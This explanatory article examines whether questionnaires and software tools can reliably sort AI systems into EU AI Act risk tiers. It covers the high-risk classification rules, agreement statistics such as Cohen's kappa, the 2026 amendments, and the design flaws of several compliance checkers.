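# Can questionnaires or automated tools reliably assign AI systems to risk tiers?

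## Risk tiers and what it means to assign them reliably

A risk tier is a legal category that determines which duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The best-known tiers are those of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under the Act, a spam filter carries almost no duties, software that sorts job applications carries many, and a social-scoring system is illegal. The company that built a system usually decides its tier first, often with a questionnaire or a software tool. How far to rely on such a tool depends on whether different users get the same tier from it, whether that tier is the one the law requires, and whether the tool still gives the right tier when the person answering would gain from a low one.

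### Why laws use tiers, and what follows from each

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, argues in its *AI Act* overview that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, but that some create dangers existing law does not cover well enough. In its example, a person turned down for a job or a public benefit can hardly show that the decision was unfair when nobody can find out why the AI system made it. A single set of rules for all AI would either impose unnecessary duties on video games or leave job applicants without enough protection from hiring software.

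The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A person assigning a tier usually does not have to estimate either one, because the legislators judged the risk of whole classes of use in advance and recorded the results as lists. The person mainly matches a description of a system against legal categories.

| Tier | Examples | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
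| Prohibited | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases | Nobody may market or use the system for the banned practice | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk | CV-sorting software; exam scoring; credit scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
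| Transparency duties only | Chatbots; generators of synthetic images, audio or text | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system; mark output as artificial | 2 August 2026; generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; AI characters in video games | No duties specific to the system | Not applicable |

Providers and deployers in every tier must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall under a separate chapter of the Act, which regulates them by capability.

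The tiers can overlap. An emotion-recognition system is normally high-risk, and the organisation using it must also inform the people exposed to it, which is a transparency duty. The Act bans the same technology in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that returns a single label for "emotion recognition" will be wrong for some users.

Most of the compliance work applies to high-risk systems. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) uses a draft of the Act, but lists duties that the final version kept: risk management, data quality standards, technical documentation, human oversight, transparency, robustness, accuracy and security. The company behind the system must also run a quality management system, monitor the AI system in use and report serious incidents.

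A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that it meets the requirements, before it goes on sale. An outside body carries out this assessment for some regulated products. Among the sensitive uses that the Act lists, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, according to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The company that chose the tier for its credit-scoring or CV-sorting software therefore also checks whether the software meets that tier's requirements.

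### The two routes into the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces the rule that decides whether a system is high-risk. There are two routes.

The product-safety route uses Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. To be high-risk by this route, a system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or its maker must intend it as a safety component of such a product. The law must also require a third party to assess the product's conformity. In 2026 legislators narrowed what counts as a safety component. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. They also moved machinery to separate rules.

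The other route runs through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system for one of the listed uses is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3). That exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions:

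- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Lawyers dispute the reach of several of these terms.

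The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, from its service desk for the Act, turns the rule into a short checklist. The user decides whether the software legally counts as an AI system, identifies its intended purpose, and then works through the Annex I route, the Annex III route, the exemption and any transitional rule. A user who misdescribes the purpose at the second step will carry that error through the remaining four.

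### Who classifies, and on what basis

The Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A provider need not charge for the system. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and a supermarket chain that screens applicants with it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both.

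The provider classifies its own system first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment that national market surveillance authorities supervise. Under this self-classification, no authority approves the tier before the system reaches the market. A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning beforehand, register the system in an EU database and hand over the assessment if an authority requests it.

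Deployers, importers and distributors sometimes have to classify systems too. If one of them changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk, the provider's duties pass to them. The same happens if one of them puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies it.

A system's tier depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The technology affects the tier only indirectly. For example, a program that ranks documents by how well they match a description is minimal-risk when sold to a library for sorting articles, but it falls within Annex III when sold to employers for ranking job applications, even if the code is identical.

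The provider writes the documents that define the system's purpose, so it also supplies most of the evidence others would use to judge its classification. Under the Commission's draft, the provider has to describe the purpose consistently across all materials, and excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if its marketing promotes them. These constraints matter only if someone compares the materials. A questionnaire that takes the stated purpose as its input will reproduce any slant in it.

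### The law as it stands in December 2026

The table's dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union regulation that amended the AI Act. It moved the date for systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

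Its recitals give the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

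The postponed part of the Act includes Article 6, except for the Commission's duty to issue guidelines on it. The guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, and the Commission released a draft in May. So until December 2027 no provider in the EU is legally required to apply the high-risk classification rules, and there is no body of official decisions to check classifications against. Researchers' measurements so far come from experiments, expert exercises and the records of other countries.

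Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on when a system reached the market. A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to its category is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the amended text, if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, provided the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

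### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater at different times, give the same system the same tier. Validity is the degree to which they give the tier that the law, correctly applied, requires. Raters can agree on the wrong tier, but people may treat agreement as a sign of correctness, partly because agreement is much easier to measure.

Suppose ten compliance officers each classify a program that scores job applicants on their predicted performance and passes the ranking to a recruiter. Employment is an Annex III area, but all ten apply the exemption because they conclude that the program does only preparatory work, since the recruiter makes the final decision. They are all wrong, because the program evaluates individuals using their personal data, which is profiling, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.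 Asking ten more officers who read the rules the same way would not reveal the mistake.

Software can repeat this kind of error on a large scale. If the designer of a classification tool left out the rule on profiling, every user who enters the same facts about such a program will get the same wrong tier. A tool with fixed rules is perfectly reliable when it receives identical answers, but it is an open question whether two people describing the same system would give identical answers.

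If two raters put the same system in different tiers, and the law allows only one, at least one of them is wrong. Poor reliability therefore limits how accurate a group of raters can be, but raters who agree may still all be wrong.

Measuring validity directly requires a reference label, which is a tier that the study treats as correct. Such labels are hard to obtain for the AI Act. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Courts will have little occasion to rule on high-risk classification before the rules apply. Researchers instead use examples from the legal text or lawyers' opinions. Hanif and colleagues warn that an expert's judgement may be subjective, opaque to the public and different from what a court would decide. Strictly speaking, a study that scores a tool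 against one lawyer's labels measures the tool's agreement with that lawyer.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of systems that two raters place in the same tier. Its weakness is that raters sometimes agree by chance, and when one tier is much more common than the others, they agree by chance most of the time.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that the researcher observed, Po, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, Pe:

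κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance they could have reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 systems into high-risk and not high-risk. Each rater calls 12 systems high-risk, but only 3 systems are on both lists.

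| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| A: not high-risk | 9 | 79 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The raters agree on 3 + 79 = 82 of the 100 systems, so Po is 0.82. Pe is the agreement expected if each rater had labeled 12 systems high-risk at random. Both would label a given system high-risk with probability 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144 and not high-risk with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7744, so Pe is 0.0144 + 0.7744 = 0.7888. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.0312 / 0.2112, or about 0.15. By reading the descriptions and applying the law, A and B agreed on about three more systems than the 79 expected from random labeling.

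Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed a related measure based on disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do / De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the raters' labels and reassigned them at random. For A and B, Do is 0.18 and De is about 0.212, so alpha is also about 0.15.

With two raters and complete data, the two measures usually give similar values. Alpha is better suited to messier studies because it can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that confusing "prohibited" with "minimal risk" counts more than confusing neighbouring tiers. This weighting assumes that the tiers are ordered, which is a little artificial because the AI Act's tiers overlap.

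Krippendorff also proposed thresholds. Researchers should rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80, and not rely on anything lower. These figures are conventions from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, and Krippendorff said the choice of threshold should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be. Requiring 0.80 is reasonable where a label decides whether people get legal protection. A and B each called 12 systems high-risk but agreed on only 3 of them. If each still called 12 high-risk, they would need to agree on 9 to pass the lower threshold, with an alpha of 0.72, and on 10 to pass the higher one, with an alpha of 0.81.

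### Why rare tiers make raw agreement misleading

Agreement of 82 percent would be stronger evidence of reliability if high-risk systems were common. If A and B had each called 50 of the 100 systems high-risk and still agreed on 82, they would be expected to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.64. The lower the share of high-risk systems, the more of the raw agreement comes from easy cases such as spam filters.

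The same point applies to accuracy. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 12 of 100 systems are high-risk and a tool labels all 100 "not high-risk". The tool is right about 88 systems, a higher rate than the agreement between A and B, but it misses all 12 high-risk systems and its kappa against the correct labels is 0.

When a tier is rare, it helps to compare the high-risk lists directly. A and B each flagged 12 systems as high-risk, but they agreed on only 3 of the 21 systems that at least one of them flagged, or one in seven. If A were right about every system, B would have missed 9 of the 12 high-risk systems and wrongly flagged 9 others. Either A or B must be wrong in each of these 18 disagreements, so the two sets of labels contain at least 18 errors in total.

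Kappa also depends on how common each tier is. If two raters working independently each recognise 90 percent of high-risk systems and correctly clear 90 percent of the others, their expected kappa is 0.64 in a sample where half the systems are high-risk, but 0.43 in a sample where 12 percent are. The raters are equally accurate in both samples, and their raw agreement is 82 percent in each. Comparing kappas from two studies therefore means little unless the studies had a similar mix of systems.

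Small numbers also make kappa unstable. If A and B in the example had one more high-risk system in common, with the totals unchanged, kappa would have risen from 0.15 to 0.24. Many samples of AI systems are smaller than 100, so a handful of high-risk cases can decide the result.

### What each kind of error costs

Under-classification means assigning a tier lower than the law requires. When a high-risk system is under-classified, the people it assesses lose the safeguards of that tier. An applicant may be rejected by a program that had no data quality checks or human oversight, and may never learn that these safeguards were missing.

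A wrongly claimed Article 6(3) exemption is easier to find than an Annex III system that its provider never recognised as one, because a provider claiming the exemption must write an assessment and register the system in the EU database. In the second case the provider has no such duty, so an authority may have nothing to start from. The provider can be penalised if either error is discovered, but by then the system has already been in use.

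Over-classification means assigning a system to a higher tier than the law requires. Hanif and colleagues note that it leads companies to spend money on unnecessary conformity assessments and delays products from reaching the market. The expense grows, they add, when a company has to evaluate every new idea as well as every finished product. Useful systems may never be released, and a provider that mistakes a lawful system for a prohibited one will withdraw it.

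In 2026, the legislators responded to this cost by rewriting the definition of a safety component, because the old wording risked stretching the high-risk tier further than the risks justified. They also extended simplified technical documentation to somewhat larger firms. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers these changes more cosmetic than real and the demands on high-risk systems still excessive. Heavier duties increase both what a provider loses by classifying a system too high and what it could save by classifying it too low.

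A provider pays for over-classification itself, while under-classification mostly harms applicants, borrowers, pupils and patients who had no part in the decision. Even an honest provider has more reason to double-check an answer that raises its compliance costs than one that lowers them, so its mistakes will probably lean toward under-classification.

Overall accuracy does not show this difference. Suppose again that 12 of 100 systems are high-risk. One tool misses 6 of them and raises no false alarms, while another finds all 12 but wrongly flags 6 others. Both tools are 94% accurate, but the first leaves everyone assessed by the six missed systems without the protection the Act prescribes, while the second makes six providers pay for compliance work they did not need.

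## What legal analysis shows about the classification rules

Calling a classification wrong assumes that the law has a right answer for that system. Article 6 gives one for many systems. Spam filters are not on any list, and a program that ranks job applicants falls under a listed use and profiles people, so its tier is beyond serious dispute. For other systems, two careful lawyers with the same facts could reach different tiers, because some of Article 6's criteria can be looked up but others have to be interpreted.

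| Step | What a reader can look up | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I: the component | Whether the law that governs the product is on the list | Whether the AI system is a "safety component" |
| Annex I: outside assessment | Which assessment procedures that law prescribes | Whether an optional procedure counts, and whether health and safety is the reason for it |
| Annex III | The wording of the listed uses | Whether the intended purpose includes one of them |
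| Article 6(3) exemption | The wording of the four conditions | Whether a task is "narrow", "procedural" or "preparatory", and whether it "materially influences" a decision |
| Profiling | Whether the system processes personal data | Whether it evaluates "personal aspects" of someone |

These steps apply only if the software counts as an AI system, which depends mainly on whether it infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission has issued separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

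### Safety components

The Annex I route starts with an easy question. The annex lists laws, the list is closed, and a manufacturer normally knows which law governs its product. The harder question is whether the AI system is a safety component of that product. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 break the definition into two tests, and passing either one is enough:

- the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property
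- a failure or malfunction of the system endangers the health and safety of persons or property, whatever the provider intended.

The draft illustrates the difference with household gas appliances. Software that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave people cold or raise their bill. Like the combustion software, a system that times the closing of lift doors may exist to move people efficiently, but it can injure someone if it fails.

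The two tests call for different evidence. Instructions and sales materials show what the provider intends, but working out what a fault would do requires looking at the system's architecture and analysing how it can fail. A compliance officer filling in a questionnaire will usually have the instructions and sales materials but may need an engineer for the technical evidence.

The Commission's draft also sets no probability threshold for the failure test, saying only that the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. It lists smart thermostats among its standard examples of products outside the category, but adds that a thermostat falls inside if its failure could endanger health. A footnote makes this depend on the design and on foreseeable conditions of use, especially where children or vulnerable people are concerned. Two engineers could therefore read the rule correctly and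 still classify the same thermostat differently, if one assumes healthy users in a mild climate and the other assumes a frail pensioner in winter.

People who know the term "safety component" from other product laws can also misclassify a system by applying the definition they know. The Commission treats the AI Act's definition as self-standing, so the definitions in the laws listed in Annex I are irrelevant to the tier. Those definitions can be much narrower. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, a safety component must serve a safety function and endanger people if it fails. It must also be sold separately, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The AI Act requires only one of the first two conditions and neither of the others. An engineer using the machinery definition would therefore overlook efficiency software that could injure someone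 if it failed, because it was not designed as a safety device.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

In a recital to the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, the legislators acknowledged that the original definition was too unclear for providers to determine whether a system qualified. They added the meaning of "safety function" to the definition and three paragraphs to Article 6. The first excludes convenience and efficiency systems, the second brings them back in if their failure would endanger health and safety, and the third concerns outside assessment.

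Most of this was already in the Commission's May draft, and the examples above would probably be classified the same way. The combustion software is still a safety component if a fault could fill a house with carbon monoxide. Raposo describes the 2026 changes as more cosmetic than real, which fits this part of them well. The amendment did not change the Annex III list or the four conditions of the exemption.

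It may also have introduced a new doubt about systems that endanger only property. The definition covers danger to persons or property, but the second new paragraph, which brings efficiency systems back in, mentions only "health and safety". An optimiser whose failure could wreck expensive equipment but could not hurt anyone seems to meet the definition. The first new paragraph seems to exclude it, and the second does not clearly restore it. A lawyer could argue that "health and safety" is shorthand for the full phrase, or that the legislators left property out on purpose. The May draft cannot resolve the point because it predates the wording.

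Under the amendment, Article 6(1) still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the detailed requirements will now come through machinery law, in rules that must apply by 2 August 2028. A camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area is therefore still high-risk, but a classification tool that attached the AI Act's standard list of duties to it would get the duties wrong.

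### When a law "requires" outside assessment

The second Annex I condition depends on whether product law "requires" a third party to assess the product. The answer is not obvious for laws that let a manufacturer assess certain products itself if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting legal requirements. The law on toys is one example.

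The European Commission interprets the rules to mean that choosing self-assessment does not change a product's tier, and the same position appears in a recital of the EU's toy safety law. A talking toy can therefore be high-risk under a condition about third-party assessment even if no third party examines it. In the July regulation, the legislators confirmed that manufacturers can still choose self-assessment, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems.

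A questionnaire has to ask whether the law would require a third-party assessment if the manufacturer did not use the standards. If it only asks "Does a third party assess your product?", a toy maker that uses the standards could truthfully answer no and receive too low a tier.

The new third paragraph covers products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. If those risks do not affect health and safety, the product no longer meets the condition.

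### Matching a system to the Annex III list

A system used in a school or a personnel department is high-risk only if it matches one of the uses listed under education or employment, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive. Human involvement makes no difference at this step, because it does not change what the system is for.

Some of the draft's examples make a vague phrase easier to apply by tying it to a fact the provider would know. The list covers remote biometric identification but not biometric verification. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is performing verification, so it falls outside this listed use, but it falls inside if it also compares the face with a criminal database. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), in a summary of the draft for clients, highlights two similar contrasts. A system that grades university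 students is high-risk, but one that grades users of a language-learning app is not if the app leads to no qualification. Predicting whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but predicting where crime will occur is not.

The draft is less consistent on sole traders. Several listed uses, including credit scoring, cover only the evaluation of "natural persons", or human beings as opposed to companies. The draft says self-employed people count as natural persons in relation to their commercial activity. The example that follows is software that scores the owner of a small business that is not a separate legal entity. The Commission concludes that this software does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A reader who starts from the definition would probably classify such software as high-risk, unlike one who starts from the example.

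When several parts together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as one system. A part that would have been exempt on its own then loses its exemption, unless it is "genuinely separable" and does not shape or feed outputs that materially influence the decision. The maker of a document-sorting module may not know what its customers will connect the module to, and so may be unable to tell whether the module is exempt.

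### The four conditions of the exemption

Under the European Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) may count as exempt even if some risk remains. Although that provision opens with the idea of "significant risk", providers do not have to assess risk as an additional test, which removes one of the vaguest terms from their task. They still have to apply another vague term, because the Commission tells them in the same paragraph to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the principle that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Act's recitals explain material influence as an effect on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome.

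The draft gives clear examples of what does and does not count as a "narrow procedural task". Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts. Scoring or ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful", generally does not. A visa office's system can scan files, put them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and still qualify, as long as it hides nothing and does not assess credibility. Near-duplicates are harder to classify, because deciding that two letters from an employer are equivalent, so that an official can skip one, involves a small judgment about evidence.

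The condition on **improving a completed human activity** applies when a person has finished the work and reached a result, and the software only refines it. The refinement should not alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. The draft's examples of acceptable systems include software that flags errors in finished work. Suppose such software finds an arithmetic mistake in a housing benefit decision, and the official's correction changes the amount the claimant receives. One lawyer could attribute the change to the official and exempt the software, while another could object that the payment would not have changed without the software.

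Software for **detecting patterns in past decisions** is allowed a larger effect. It may flag a decision that departs from earlier ones, and a person may then reverse that decision, but only after a "meaningful and comprehensive" review. A tool that compares completed eligibility checks for quality assurance can qualify. Whether the review is meaningful depends on how the customer's staff work. The provider can prescribe this in the instructions but cannot observe it when choosing the tier.

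A **preparatory task** must come before the assessment and supply only general input to it. Software that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions qualifies, unless it also recommends an outcome for the case. Wilson Sonsini's example is a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search them, and the recitals also name searching as a preparatory task. But a search tool has to show its results in some order, and if it puts the best-matching candidates first, it is ranking people. The same product could therefore be accurately described as either searching CVs or ranking candidates.

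The structure of the exemption also tilts errors toward under-classification, even when the reader has no financial interest in the result, unless the rule on profiling intervenes. A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, so a reader who examines all four has four chances to grant the exemption wrongly. If a system meets none of them and the reader has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, assuming the mistakes are independent. Wrongly rejecting a condition, by contrast, changes nothing if the reader correctly accepts another.

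### Profiling

The AI Act's rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people is less mechanical than it sounds. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the definition has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, health, finances or behaviour. An AI system always meets the first element and the provider can check the second, but deciding whether the system meets the third takes judgment.

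According to the European Commission's draft, sorting people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the purpose includes predicting something or drawing a conclusion about them. A customs system that rates shipments using details of their route, contents and payment does not profile anyone, because it assesses goods.

A system can be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the person the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern, and the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system could otherwise meet the condition on decision patterns, but profiling the recruiters makes it high-risk. A questionnaire that asked only about profiling applicants would misclassify this system.

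Even so, this rule probably removes more doubt than it creates. Many of the disputed exemptions concern software that scores or ranks individuals, and most such software evaluates personal aspects of them. In those cases, the provider does not need to settle whether the task is preparatory. For the CV search tool, the provider still has to decide whether ordering candidates by their match to a job amounts to evaluating them. It does if the tool predicts who would do the job well, but probably not if the tool only lists people who hold a particular licence.

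### The pyramid and the decision diagram

The Commission explains the Act with a pyramid of four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) argues that this picture is wrong in ways that affect classification. The paper starts from the premise that every AI system must belong to exactly one level, which determines the rules that apply.

The "limited risk" level fails this test because the transparency duties it represents can also apply to high-risk systems, as they do for emotion recognition. A reader who finds a system under "high risk" on the pyramid has no reason to check the level below, and so may miss those duties.

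The pyramid also omits a level that Gil Gasiola calls "non-high risk". A system exempted under Article 6(3) is not high-risk, but it still carries documentation and registration duties that a spam filter does not. The pyramid leaves out exceptions to the prohibitions too. Some reflect a balance between competing interests, and others apply because the excessive risk is absent. For example, the medical and safety exception for emotion recognition at work normally moves a system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk tier.

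Gil Gasiola proposes replacing the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final risk level. Exceptions appear as branches. For designers of software tools, the lesson is to report both a risk level and a separate answer on transparency duties.

The diagram helps by putting the questions in the right order, but it does not make them easier to answer. For example, "Does the system perform only a narrow procedural task?" requires a yes or no, but the right answer is often unclear. Readers who interpret the legal text differently will disagree on the corresponding question in the diagram. They can at least see which question they disagree on, and a tool that records every answer would let an authority see it too.

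### The status and reception of the guidelines

The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, also gives the 23 July deadline and the year-end schedule. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The final version will have to take account of the July amendment.

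Lawyers have mostly welcomed the detail. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the draft as the rigorous guidance industry had asked for, and notes that it came out in the same week that the rules it explains were postponed. Wilson Sonsini, which counts more than 130 pages of examples, concludes that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk tier broadly. Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines although they are not binding. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy adds that a provider who departs from them needs to document its reasons. Law firms and compliance vendors earn money from complicated rules, so they have an incentive to say that providers need careful advice, but their view that the guidelines will matter in practice is plausible.

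Wilson Sonsini also advises companies to draft promotional materials, contracts and instructions carefully, and to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk system. This is sound advice for a company whose product really is low-risk, but a company with a riskier product can also follow it.

### Whether practice will narrow the doubt

Much of this uncertainty may well be temporary. EU law has sorted medical devices into risk classes since the 1990s, and manufacturers, assessment bodies, authorities and courts have worked through many borderline products in that time. A similar record can build up under the AI Act. The European Commission plans to collect more practical cases from providers, deployers and national authorities, partly through its service desk and through regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's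 supervision. The Court of Justice can settle the meaning of a term for the whole EU. The draft already makes some questions nearly mechanical to answer, such as those about the border gate and the toy maker's choice of procedure.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. Most devices above the lowest risk class can't go on sale until an outside body has been involved, so someone other than the manufacturer is likely to check a doubtful classification. Apart from some biometric systems, Annex III systems have no such outside check before they reach the market. A borderline case will come to light only if an authority investigates, a customer objects or the provider asks for advice, and the Court can rule only on disputes that reach it.

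The rules may also change while people are still learning to apply them. The Commission reviews the Annex III list every year and can add, amend or remove uses under set conditions. It can also modify the four conditions of the exemption. Legislators rewrote the definition of a safety component before any provider had to apply the old one.

Worked examples will help most with systems that resemble them. They will help less with new kinds of product, where providers have no earlier decision to copy and most need a tool. Anyone who builds a classification tool now must interpret each term the rules leave open, and two builders with competent lawyers could interpret the same term differently.

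## How questionnaires turn answers into a tier

A classification questionnaire can combine answers by branching or by scoring. In a branching questionnaire, such as Gil Gasiola's decision diagram, each answer determines the next question until the user reaches a tier. This suits the EU AI Act because Article 6 is already a chain of conditions. In a scored questionnaire, answers earn points and the total determines the level. The Canadian government uses this method to assess its own automated decision systems.

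### The branching questionnaire at Siemens

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, describe a web tool that they built at the engineering company Siemens for staff without legal training. They derived the questions from the final text of the Act, and two legal experts checked them. The user answers in this order:

| Step | What the user answers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
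| Scope | Whether the system has a link to the EU, and whether an exclusion such as military or scientific use applies | A system outside the Act is "out of scope" |
| Definition of AI | Whether the system generates outputs from data, makes decisions with some autonomy and infers responses instead of following only fixed rules | "No" also means "out of scope" |
| Prohibited practices | Which banned practices, if any, the system is for | Any match means prohibited |
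| Annex I | Whether a listed product law requires outside assessment of the system, or of a product in which it is a safety component | "Yes" means high-risk |
| Annex III | Which listed uses the system will be part of | Any match leads to the exemption |
| Exemption | Which of the four conditions the system meets, and whether it profiles people | High-risk if it meets none, or if it profiles people |
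| Transparency | Whether the system interacts directly with people, could generate synthetic content, recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Transparency duties, sometimes on top of the high-risk tier |

Some of these steps require several legal judgements. To answer the Annex I question alone, users must choose among 20 product laws, decide whether the system is a safety component, and decide whether outside assessment is required. A mistake in any of these judgements can produce a wrong answer, and the recorded answer does not show which judgement was wrong. Nine users in the company's trial said this question was difficult.

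Rewording the law in plain language can also change its meaning. The Act covers systems that operate with some autonomy and produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Siemens wording, "makes decisions with some autonomy", leaves out predictions and recommendations. Someone whose software only forecasts electricity demand could honestly answer no, and the tool would then place the software outside the Act.

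Users can open definitions, worked examples and the legal text, or contact an expert. They also describe the system's inputs, outputs and intended users. This description does not affect the calculated tier, but Schnitzer and colleagues found that people answered more confidently when they had a clear account of the system's purpose.

### The Future of Life Institute's checker

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, offers a free checker as a web form. The institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) sets out the checker's complete logic as a flowchart.

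The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* orders its questions differently from the Siemens tool. Users first choose their role, such as provider, deployer or importer, and an organisation with two roles completes the questionnaire twice. The high-risk questions come next, followed by scope, general-purpose models, exclusions, prohibited practices and transparency. According to the changelog, the Institute moved the high-risk questions forward in April 2025 so that the form could determine earlier whether a deployer or importer takes on a provider's duties.

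The order of questions should not matter if every user reaches every relevant question. But in a branching form, a faulty link can hide a question or a result from a whole group of users. According to the changelog, one such bug stopped deployers from receiving their list of obligations until the Institute fixed it in March 2024.

The flowchart conflicts with the European Commission's view that choosing self-assessment leaves the tier unchanged. According to the hint for its question on third-party assessment, users can select "No" if product law lets them opt out of such an assessment and they meet the conditions. A toy maker that follows the hint correctly could therefore wrongly avoid the high-risk result.

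The question on the Article 6(3) exemption is whether the system poses "a significant risk of harm". The four conditions and the rule on profiling appear only in the hint below it. A provider of CV-ranking software who skips the hint might answer "No", thinking that nobody gets hurt, and the software would not be classified as high-risk. The Siemens tool makes profiling a separate question, which is harder to miss.

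The checker also needs updating. In August 2026 the web form still used the Act's original text of June 2024, and its latest changelog entry was from July 2025. The flowchart lists eight prohibited practices, while the European Commission now lists nine. The Act now bans apps that generate non-consensual intimate images, but the provider of such an app would find no matching box. The provider would move on to the transparency questions and learn that it has to mark its images as artificial.

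### The European Commission's checker

The European Commission launched its own checker in October 2025 as part of a help service for the Act. According to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025), the tool helps organisations determine whether they have legal obligations and how to comply. The *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* was still in beta in April 2026. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* describes the tool's assessments as indicative.

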